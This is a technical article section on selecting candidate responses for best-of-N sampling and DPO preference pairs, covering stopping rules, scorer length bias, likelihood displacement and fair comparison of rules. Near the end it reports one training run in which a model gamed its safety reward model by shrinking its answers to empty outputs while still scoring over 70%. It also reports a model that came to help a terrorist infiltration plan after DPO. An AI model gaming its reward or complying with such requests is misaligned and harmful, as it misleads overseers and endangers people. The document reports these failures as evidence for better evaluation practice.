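Wan and colleagues compared their rule with always drawing 32 responses and keeping the best. They set c to 0.1 and the maximum to 32. The tests were 120 competition-style mathematics problems and AlpacaEval 2. These are the results with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the scorer:

| Model and task | One response | Best of 32 | BEACON | Average draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
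| Llama 3.2 3B, mathematics | 20.0% | 33.4% | 32.8% | 15.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, mathematics | 43.0% | 55.2% | 54.0% | 6.5 |
| Grok-3-mini, mathematics | 89.0% | 95.5% | 94.8% | 5.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, AlpacaEval | 16.0% | 25.0% | 23.5% | 14.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, AlpacaEval | 22.5% | 36.0% | 33.5% | 7.8 |
| Grok-3-mini, AlpacaEval | 82.0% | 94.0% | 92.8% | 4.0 |

The rule used between 50% and 88% fewer draws and scored slightly lower in every row. One mathematics problem counts for 0.8 points, so the losses in mathematics are tiny. For the Llama model, runs with five random seeds gave standard errors of 1.3 and 1.6 points, larger than the 0.6-point difference. The differences on AlpacaEval are as large as 2.5 points and are probably real, since they are all losses.

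Much of this saving would be available without a stopping rule, because accuracy hardly improves over the last twenty of 32 draws. Jacobson, Xie and Frazier (2026), in *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N*, derive a useful limit. They measure a response by its rank among everything the model might write for that prompt, from 0 to 1. A fixed pool of N has an average top rank of N/(N + 1). The best possible one-at-a-time rule, with an average of D draws, reaches 1 − 1/(2D). Setting the two equal gives

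D = (N + 1)/2

So even a perfect rule saves at most about half of the draws if the average rank stays the same. Matching the best of 32 takes at least 16.5 draws, and the 6.5 draws for Qwen can match the best of a fixed pool of at most 12. Measured by rank, the reduction from 32 to 12 comes from accepting a slightly worse top response, and the stopping rule accounts for at most the reduction from 12 to 6.5. A rule could save more if the raw score has to stay the same instead, because it can move draws from prompts where all responses are alike to prompts where they vary.

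Wan and colleagues address this with another test, in which they adjusted c until the stopping rule's average number of draws matched the size of a fixed pool. They report that the stopping rule was more accurate than the fixed pool.

Studies that hold quality constant find smaller savings. Kalayci and colleagues also learn the score distribution during sampling, but they use an optimistic estimate of the stopping threshold so that an unlucky start doesn't end the search. With four language models and two reward models, they needed 15–35% fewer responses than fixed pools of equal quality. Jacobson and colleagues allowed only two batches per prompt. To match the quality of a fixed pool of 40, they needed 25.0% fewer responses when the score distribution was known, but only 10.1% fewer when they had to estimate it.

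The fixed pools in these comparisons are also larger than many developers use. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* describes sampling four responses per prompt to build preference pairs. A stopping rule that requires at least three draws could avoid at most one of those four.

### Putting a number on the cost

The developer has to choose c, and the choice matters a good deal. Wan and colleagues give these averages:

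| c | Average draws | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 28.4 | 54.2% |
| 0.05 | 18.6 | 53.4% |
| 0.1 | 12.8 | 52.9% |
| 0.2 | 8.2 | 51.8% |
| 0.3 | 5.9 | 50.1% |
| 0.5 | 4.1 | 47.8% |

They recommend c = 0.1 as a default. In their table, the average top score minus the cost of drawing is highest there, at 1.61, compared with 0.94 for c = 0.01 and 1.02 for c = 0.5. The 0.94 makes no sense if each row is charged at its own c, because a lower cost can't reduce the best achievable net score. The figures are consistent if every row is charged at 0.1. In that case, the peak only confirms that the rule does best when c matches the cost charged, and isn't evidence that 0.1 is the right cost.

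Like a gap threshold, c has to match the scorer's scale. Jacobson and colleagues measured the standard deviation of scores for a typical prompt under different reward models. It was between 0.63 and 0.97 for two of them and between 0.005 and 0.01 for ArmoRM, the reward model used in Xiao and colleagues' experiments. With ArmoRM, c = 0.1 would be at least ten standard deviations, so sampling would always stop after the three required draws.

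The same score can also mean different things at different prompts, even under one reward model. To correct for this, Kalayci and colleagues estimate the top 1% of scores for each prompt and measure responses against that level. A response at or above it counts as 1, and a worse one counts for less according to the Bradley–Terry formula. Jacobson and colleagues use ranks for the same purpose. Scores from rollouts need neither conversion, because half a point of WebShop reward means the same thing at every prompt. For preference pairs, ranks would also discard how far apart the scores are, so the best and worst of five nearly identical responses can have very different ranks despite being almost tied.

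### One at a time or in batches

Drawing one candidate at a time uses the fewest draws, but each draw has to wait for the last score. Wan and colleagues tested batches with the Llama model on mathematics, applying the stopping rule after each batch:

| Batch size | Speed | Average draws | Extra memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00× | 15.8 | |
| 2 | 1.65× | 16.1 | 12% |
| 4 | 2.31× | 17.2 | 28% |
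| 8 | 2.85× | 19.4 | 65% |

Drawing candidates four at a time more than doubled the speed but used 9% more draws. Accuracy rose by up to 0.8 points, presumably because of the additional draws.

*Batched Pandora's Box* (Dughmi, Kalayci and colleagues, 2026) derives the best policy when every batch has a setup cost on top of the cost of its draws. If the distribution is known and there is one model to sample from, the best policy is to draw batches of one fixed size until a score passes a fixed threshold. Without a setup cost, drawing one candidate at a time is at least as good as drawing in batches.

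For example, if scores are measured by rank, each draw costs 0.005 and there is no setup cost, the bar is 0.90 and the search takes ten draws on average. With a setup cost of 0.01 per round, the same as the cost of two draws, drawing one candidate at a time would net 0.827 on average. The best batch size is then six, which nets 0.872 and takes 1.8 rounds and 10.7 draws on average. So even a small setup cost can justify fairly large batches.

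Extra draws can keep a chatbot user waiting. Jacobson and colleagues point out that N single draws take roughly N times as long as one batch of N, so they limit their method to two batches. A developer building training data can avoid most of the delay by working on many prefixes at once. While one prefix's candidate is being scored, the hardware can generate candidates for hundreds of others. Drawing one candidate at a time is then practical, unless each round requires substantial setup, such as restarting an environment or rereading a long history.

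### The preference-pair experiment

Wan and colleagues also used their rule to collect pairs for DPO. They trained Qwen2.5 7B for seven rounds on problems from the 7,500-problem MATH training set and tested it on the separate MATH500 benchmark. In each round, the current model generated new responses, an 8-billion-parameter reward model scored them, and the best and worst responses to each problem became a pair. They then trained the model for two passes over the new pairs.

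One arm of the experiment always drew 16 responses per problem, while the other used BEACON to draw between 3 and 16. Both arms dropped problems whose responses all scored the same. If every round covered all 7,500 problems, the fixed arm drew 120,000 responses per round, and the adaptive arm could have drawn as few as 22,500.

Accuracy on MATH500 was similar in the two arms throughout training, while the adaptive arm needed progressively fewer draws. This is expected, because as a model becomes more consistent, the σ of its scores shrinks, so c/σ rises and sampling stops sooner. Wan and colleagues call the experiment preliminary.

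The two arms differed in scoring as well as in the number of draws. In the adaptive arm, the researchers doubled positive scores when the final answer was right and halved them when it was wrong, and did the reverse with negative scores. They used these adjusted scores both to decide when to stop and to pick the pair. In the fixed arm, they used the reward model's scores unchanged.

Suppose the two highest scores are 2 for a correct solution and 3 for a wrong one. The fixed arm uses the wrong solution as the chosen response. In the adaptive arm, the scores become 4 and 1.5, so the correct solution is chosen instead. Only the adaptive arm therefore used the answer key. Its better labels could have made up for its smaller pools, and the experiment can't separate the two effects. A fair test would give both arms the adjusted scores and add a third arm with a small fixed pool, about the size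 of the adaptive arm's average pool.

The rule may also produce many weak pairs. It stops early when all the scores are close together, whether the problem is easy or hopeless. In the main experiments, about 20% of MATH500 problems stopped at three draws with σ below 0.1. Three such scores can differ by at most 0.17, on a scale of roughly −3 to 3. The DPO experiment removed only exact ties, so such pairs would have gone into training. Stopping early on these prompts is sensible, but a gap threshold should then remove the pairs.

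### Giving the rejected action a value

Wan and colleagues' rule maximizes the best score minus a penalty for drawing candidates. This is the right goal for answering a question, but a training pair also needs an action to reject, and the goal doesn't include the value of finding one.

A simple extension is to value the score gap instead. The following derivation is not from the literature, and the rule is untested. Let a be the number of standard deviations by which the best candidate lies above the mean, and b the number by which the worst lies below it. By symmetry, the expected fall in the lowest score from one more draw is s × v(b). A single draw can't improve both ends of an existing pair, so the two effects simply add up:

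continue while s × [v(a) + v(b)] > c

a and b can only grow, so the value of another draw can only shrink. If the distribution is known, looking one draw ahead is therefore enough to decide whether to stop.

When c is 0.1 standard deviations, sampling stops, for example, once the best and worst candidates are both 1.26 standard deviations from the mean, or once one is at 1.5 and the other at 1.09. Numerical integration gives an average of about 10 draws and an average gap of 3.30 standard deviations between the best and worst. The best fixed pool for the same c also has 10 candidates, but its average gap is 3.08. A fixed pool would need 12 or 13 candidates to match the stopping rule's average gap. The rule's advantage is modest, and having to estimate the mean and spread would reduce it.

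The extended rule takes nearly twice as many draws as the original, and about half of the extra value it counts comes from worse rejected actions. For whole responses, that value is doubtful because Xiao and colleagues' results barely changed as the rejected response moved from the mean to two standard deviations below it, and fell at the extreme. It would make sense to multiply v(b) by a weight below 1 and to give no credit for going below two standard deviations. The second change replaces v(b) with v(b) − v(2) until b reaches 2, and with zero after that.

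If the weight is close to zero, this reduces to the original rule with a minimum number of draws. The worst of three candidates averages 0.85 standard deviations below the mean, well inside the range that worked for Xiao and colleagues. BEACON's three required draws may therefore provide a good enough rejected response without any extension.

A floor on the credit doesn't stop an extreme candidate from turning up by chance. About one in five pools of ten candidates contains a score more than two standard deviations below the mean. BEACON's treatment of outliers doesn't keep such a candidate out of the pair, because it changes only the estimates of μ and σ. In the DPO experiment, the lowest-scoring response still became the rejected one. The developer can instead use the lowest-scoring candidate above the floor as the rejected response.

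An agent's steps may call for a higher weight because a click that ruins the task is short and easy to imitate, and the agent may make that mistake again, whereas a chatbot's rarest failures are unlikely to recur. Only a training run can show whether pairs built around such clicks improve an agent enough to justify the extra draws.

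## Checking the pairs and comparing selection rules fairly

Some faults in a set of pairs can be found before training, and most checks for them need only the texts and scores from the selection step.

| Check | Fault it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Share of pools with tied scores or identical actions | The scorer's scale is too coarse, the temperature is too low, or a stopping rule ended after one draw |
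| Spread of the score gaps | Many gaps near zero mean weak pairs; many at the maximum suggest that a fixed penalty is creating them |
| Length of the chosen action minus length of the rejected one | The scorer favours long or short text regardless of quality |
| Share of rejected actions that are malformed or cut off | Training will mostly teach formatting |
| Average gap after fresh rescoring | Luck created part of the gap |

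### Malformed and cut-off actions

Best-versus-worst selection concentrates broken outputs on the rejected side. If 5% of candidates are malformed or hit the token limit, and the scorer always ranks them last, the rejected action is one of them in 23% of pools of five and 56% of pools of sixteen. Comparing their share among the rejected actions with their share among all candidates shows how strong this effect is.

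In *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits*, Cieślak and Łubiński (2026) trained language models to write engine designs and gave every design that their program couldn't parse a score of −1,000. They paired the top four of 16 designs with the bottom four, so unparseable designs went to the rejected side. Their 7-billion-parameter starting model produced a parseable design 76% of the time. If failures occurred at random across pools drawn from that model, about 80% of the rejected designs would have been unparseable. A gap threshold can't remove these pairs, because the 1,000-point penalty gives them the widest gaps.

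### Length differences

Scorers can be biased toward either longer or shorter answers. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested reward models on school mathematics, using correct solutions in a concise version and in a version two to three times as long. An older model, DeBERTa, scored the correct solution above an incorrect one 49.5% of the time when the correct solution was concise and 83.7% when it was verbose. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama reward model, the rate fell from 81.2% with concise solutions to 56.2% with verbose ones.

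A developer can test a judge model by padding some responses. *Judging the Judges* (2026) uses 50 pairs of a response and a longer version with no new facts, plus 25 pairs of a complete answer and a copy cut to about 40% of its length. Three of the judges favoured the padded versions, with bias scores of 0.24 to 0.44, where zero means no preference. The same three could still detect missing content, since they picked the complete answer over the shortened one 88% to 100% of the time.

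A larger pool makes the problem worse. If scores and lengths follow a joint normal distribution, the expected length difference within a pair is

correlation between score and length × standard deviation of length × expected gap in standard deviations

If the correlation between score and length is 0.3 and the standard deviation of length is 100 tokens, the chosen response is on average 34 tokens longer than the rejected one in pools of two, 70 tokens longer in pools of five and 106 tokens longer in pools of sixteen.

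Training then passes the bias on to the model. *BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) used comparisons by 227 human annotators, who, when one response was much longer, preferred it about 73% of the time. After DPO, the average answer grew from 289 to 385 tokens for a 0.5-billion-parameter model and from 310 to 378 for an 8-billion-parameter model. *Earlier Tokens Contribute More* (2025) finds that DPO's loss is larger on pairs whose chosen response is longer, so training concentrates on those pairs.

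Ferrara and colleagues correct for this by adding a learned bias term θ to the margin:

loss = −log σ(h + θ × d)

Here d is 1 if the chosen response has at least 1.5 times as many words as the rejected one, −1 if the reverse is true, and 0 otherwise. For the 8-billion-parameter model, θ settled at about 0.7. At h = 0, this lowers a pair's weight from 0.50 to 0.33 if the chosen response is that much longer and raises it to 0.67 if the rejected one is. The correction removed about half of the lengthening. An older method with a fixed length penalty removed 77% to 89%, but its models were then biased towards the shorter response, so a drop in length alone doesn't show that the bias has gone.

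Longer answers can also be better, so how to correct for length is a matter of judgement. A sensible first step is to check whether the score gap remains among pairs of similar length.

### Scoring a sample again

New rollouts for the same two actions show how much of the measured gap was luck. If true values and errors are normally distributed, with standard deviations a and b, the share of the average gap that survives is

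a²/(a² + b²)

That is half when a = b, as in the earlier budget example, and nothing when all the actions are equally good.

Rescoring a random sample of 200 pairs with four new rollouts per action takes 1,600 rollouts and would estimate the average gap with a standard error of about 0.03. The new scores for any single pair are still noisy, so some pairs will appear reversed by chance. If the new average gap is less than half the original, more rollouts per candidate would probably help more than a larger pool.

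A reward model normally gives the same text the same score every time, so running it again adds no information. Checking its scores requires a second scorer, which may also reveal a consistent bias that repeated grading by one judge would miss.

### When the chosen action becomes less likely

Because the DPO loss depends only on the ratio of the chosen action's probability to the rejected action's, both probabilities can fall during training, an effect known as likelihood displacement. Suppose the reference model gives the chosen action a probability of 0.4 and the rejected one 0.1, a ratio of 4. Doubling only the chosen probability, to 0.8, raises the ratio to 8. Halving it to 0.2 while cutting the rejected probability to 0.005 raises the ratio to 40, so the loss is lower. But this also raises the total probability of all other actions, which nobody has compared with anything, from 0.5 to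 nearly 0.8.

*Rethinking DPO* traces the problem to the logarithm. The slope of the loss with respect to the rejected response's probability contains the factor 1/π(a⁻|x), which grows without limit as that probability approaches zero, so the rejected response can dominate training. This explains why the loss allows the fall, but I don't think it fully explains why the fall happens in training.

If every action had its own separate parameter, a small DPO step on one pair would change the log probability of the chosen action in proportion to

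1 − π(a⁺|x) + π(a⁻|x)

This is never negative, so the chosen action could not become less likely. But a real network uses the same parameters for both actions, so making the rejected action less likely can also make a similar chosen action less likely. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) cites earlier work showing that this is most likely to happen when the two responses are similar. That is a reason to count near-identical pairs, as well as exact copies, before training.

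*Rethinking DPO* tracked the effect in a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, trained for 100 passes over 1% of a public preference dataset. The log probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses both fell, the rejected one faster, and so did the combined probability of the two responses. A hundred passes is far more than usual, so the size of the effect is weak evidence of what happens in ordinary runs. But *ACPO* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a model that handles images and text, where the probability of the chosen response rose at first, then fell after about 1,000 steps. A developer should therefore log the two probabilities separately throughout the run, preferably on held-out pairs, because the loss and the margin can keep improving while the chosen action becomes less likely.

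A moderate fall can be harmless if the probability moves to equally good wordings, but it can also do damage. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) describes a small Gemma model that at first refused to help a terrorist organization infiltrate a government agency, then complied after DPO had moved probability away from refusals. The surest way to tell the difference is to sample new actions at held-out prefixes during training and score them. For the shopping agent, this would show whether the lost probability went to another suitable sneaker or to a button that doesn't exist.

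If the damage is real, there are two common changes to the loss. One is the imitation term that several agent projects already use. With β = 0.1 and an imitation weight of 1, that term pushes the chosen response up at least ten times as hard as DPO does, so training is then mostly imitation. The other is the bounded loss from *Rethinking DPO*, which replaces the rejected probability with

λ × π(a⁻|x) + (1 − λ) × π_ref(a⁻|x)

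With λ = 0.5, this can't fall below half of the reference probability, so pushing the rejected response's probability towards zero gains little. For a single pair, if the loss falls at every step, the chosen response's probability also stays above half of its starting value. On a test of instruction following, the bounded loss scored 27.15 against 25.25 for DPO with the small model, and 74.28 against 72.73 with a 7-billion-parameter model. Each result comes from one run, so the gains could be partly luck.

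### What a fair comparison holds equal

Once the pairs are sound, selection rules should be compared at equal total compute, including the compute used for scoring and for discarded candidates. In the ten-step task with four rollouts per candidate, producing up to ten pairs takes 950 actions with pools of five and 380 with pools of two. A budget of 950,000 actions therefore produces up to 10,000 pairs from pools of five or up to 25,000 from pools of two.

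With equal compute, the rules produce different numbers of pairs, and more pairs usually mean more training updates. A second comparison should use the same number of pairs from each dataset and the same number of training steps. The equal-compute comparison shows which rule to use on a given budget, and the equal-pairs comparison shows whether that rule's pairs are better.

An adaptive rule should be compared with the best fixed N, chosen on validation tasks from a range such as 2, 3, 5 and 8. Reward Rising Optimization, for example, has no published comparison with a fixed pool of two. Other settings, such as β and the learning rate, should be tuned with equal effort for every rule.

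Each rule also needs runs with several seeds. If results vary between runs with a standard deviation of 1 point, three runs per rule can reliably distinguish only differences above about 2.3 points, and ten runs per rule lower this threshold to 0.9. Some of the runs should use newly sampled pools, because changing only the training seed misses the variation that comes from sampling.

Finally, the evaluator should not be the scorer that built the pairs, since that scorer's errors could make a rule look better than it is. Even a separate evaluator can share the scorer's biases. The reward model that Ferrara and colleagues used as a judge ranked their 8-billion-parameter models almost exactly by answer length. For an agent, the final result on unseen tasks is a better measure, if the program checking it tests the right thing.

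Melikidze and colleagues show how much it matters to count the responses each rule sends to the judge. In their experiments, best-versus-worst selection beat random pairs, but the judge had to score 30 responses per prompt instead of two. They also tested a rule that needs only two judged responses. A small model predicts each response's score and how uncertain that prediction is. The rule then draws plausible scores from these predictions and uses them to pick a likely best and a likely worst response for the judge. This rule gained an average of 12.7 points across four benchmarks, compared with 11.1 for scoring all 30. Based on measured variation between runs, they treat differences of at least 0.8 points as significant.

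With this rule or a similar one, 5,000 to 10,000 pairs gave better models than 60,000 random pairs, so the advantage doesn't come only from more judging. All 30 responses still have to be generated, which limits the savings for chatbots. Predicting first could save much more for an agent scored by rollouts. With five candidates and four rollouts each, rolling out only two of the candidates would cut the rollouts at a step from 20 to 8, though nobody appears to have tried this.

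### Active selection against random pairs

Oh and colleagues reported a less encouraging result for active pair selection in *Random Is Hard to Beat*. Using online DPO, they compared random pairs with pairs chosen by active preference learning, which tries to pick the most informative ones. Both rules had the same prompts, the same number of labels and 625 training steps, with three seeds per setting.

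The active rule first picks the prompts where the model is least certain, measured by the average negative log probability of its responses. Among these, it keeps the pairs with the largest DPO margin in either direction, and only then asks the judge for a label. These are the win rates over the starting model for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on general instructions, with the same judge labelling the pairs and evaluating the result:

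| Judge | Random pairs | Active selection |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 49.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 58.1% | 51.6% |
| GPT-5-nano | 53.4% | 49.1% |

Active selection also took 181 seconds per cycle of selection and training, compared with 9 seconds for random pairs, so a comparison at equal compute would have favoured random selection even more.

The active rule did prevent some collapses, but not reliably. On harmlessness prompts, some runs with random pairs had collapsed under two judges, while the active rule kept the small Gemma model's benchmark accuracy nearly unchanged with those same judges. With a weak judge on general instructions, however, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model lost 9.4 points on average under the active rule and gained 1.1 with random pairs.

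These results don't show that random pairs beat best-versus-worst pairs, because the active rule chooses pairs without using the judge's scores. It favours pairs that the model already separates widely. When the judge agrees with the model, these pairs get little weight in the DPO update, which may be why the rule did poorly. Melikidze and colleagues' rules instead selected pairs with wide gaps in predicted quality, among responses from 30 different models.

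One run in the study also shows why the evaluator matters. As a Gemma model trained with a safety reward model, the average length of its answers fell from 206 characters to 97 after 100 steps and to 4 after 300. From step 500, all 16 sampled answers were empty, yet the win rate according to that reward model was above 70%. Logging the average length and the share of empty outputs would have exposed the failure within the first few hundred steps.

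### A good selector that builds poor pairs

Two scorers can agree that the trail sneaker is the best click but disagree about which click to reject. Choosing a scorer only by how well it picks the best output from a pool can miss this difference.

Cieślak and Łubiński tested this with their engine designs, which had to be feasible and also meet a mass budget. Their scorer rated the two requirements separately, and they combined the ratings as

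w × feasibility score + mass score

They also tried a gate, which ranks designs by mass but puts any design that looks infeasible far below the others. Each rule built 4,000 pairs from the same pools for the same 1.5-billion-parameter model. After training, the researchers drew 16 designs per task, used one common selector to pick a design, and checked it with an exact solver. The results are averages over three seeds:

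| Rule for building pairs | Feasibility difference | Pairs shared with the gate | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| w = 1 | 0.64 | 10% | 59.6% |
| w = 0.005 | 0.13 | 21% | 57.1% |
| w = 0.1 | 0.48 | 15% | 77.0% |
| Gate | 0.48 | 100% | 75.8% |

The feasibility difference is the share of chosen designs that were feasible minus the share of rejected ones.

The weight of 0.005 was tuned on validation data for picking one design. On pools from trained models, it captured 88% of the possible gain from selection, close to the gate's 92%, but it was the worst of the four for building pairs. Most designs in those later pools were already feasible, so a rule could give feasibility almost no weight and still choose well. Only about a quarter of the starting model's designs were feasible, and pairs that hardly differed in feasibility taught it little about the requirement it most often failed. Pairs built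 with w = 1 had the opposite weakness, differing little in mass.

Comparing the pairs directly is a quick check, because two rules that share nearly all their pairs have nearly the same DPO loss. In Cieślak and Łubiński's experiments, all three rules that shared at least 79% of their pairs with the gate finished within 0.7 points of it. Low overlap doesn't necessarily mean different results, since w = 0.1 shared only 15% of its pairs with the gate and did as well.

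They then tried to choose w by balancing the two differences, in a preregistered test on programs that process heart recordings. This method failed to match the gate in all three model families. The clearest case was Phi, which succeeded 52.3% of the time with this method and 71.5% with the gate. A single fixed program that ignored the task's requirements scored 51.2%, so Phi had learned almost nothing useful from the balanced pairs. A trivial baseline like this makes it easier to see when a comparison between two rules is meaningless.

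The paper's title refers to a related trap for anyone who trains in several rounds. After training, the feasibility scorer seemed to get much worse. The chance that it ranked a successful design above a failed one fell from 80% to 51%, about the same as a coin flip. Yet it still recognized infeasible designs well. Nearly all the remaining failures were feasible designs with the wrong mass, which a feasibility scorer has no way to detect. If q is the share of failures that already meet the scorer's own requirement, even a perfect scorer reaches only

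1 − q/2

At q = 0.97, that is 51.5%.

Retraining the scorer on the new outputs can make it less accurate, because those outputs contain few examples of the failure it is meant to catch. In the heart-recording task, a scorer that was nearly perfect at detecting its target failure fell to between 52% and 91% accuracy, measured the same way, after it was retrained on labels for overall success. Labelling outputs by the requirement the scorer checks, and mixing in older outputs, kept its accuracy at 100%. A developer who builds new pairs after each round should therefore save some early failures, both to test the scorer and to retrain it.
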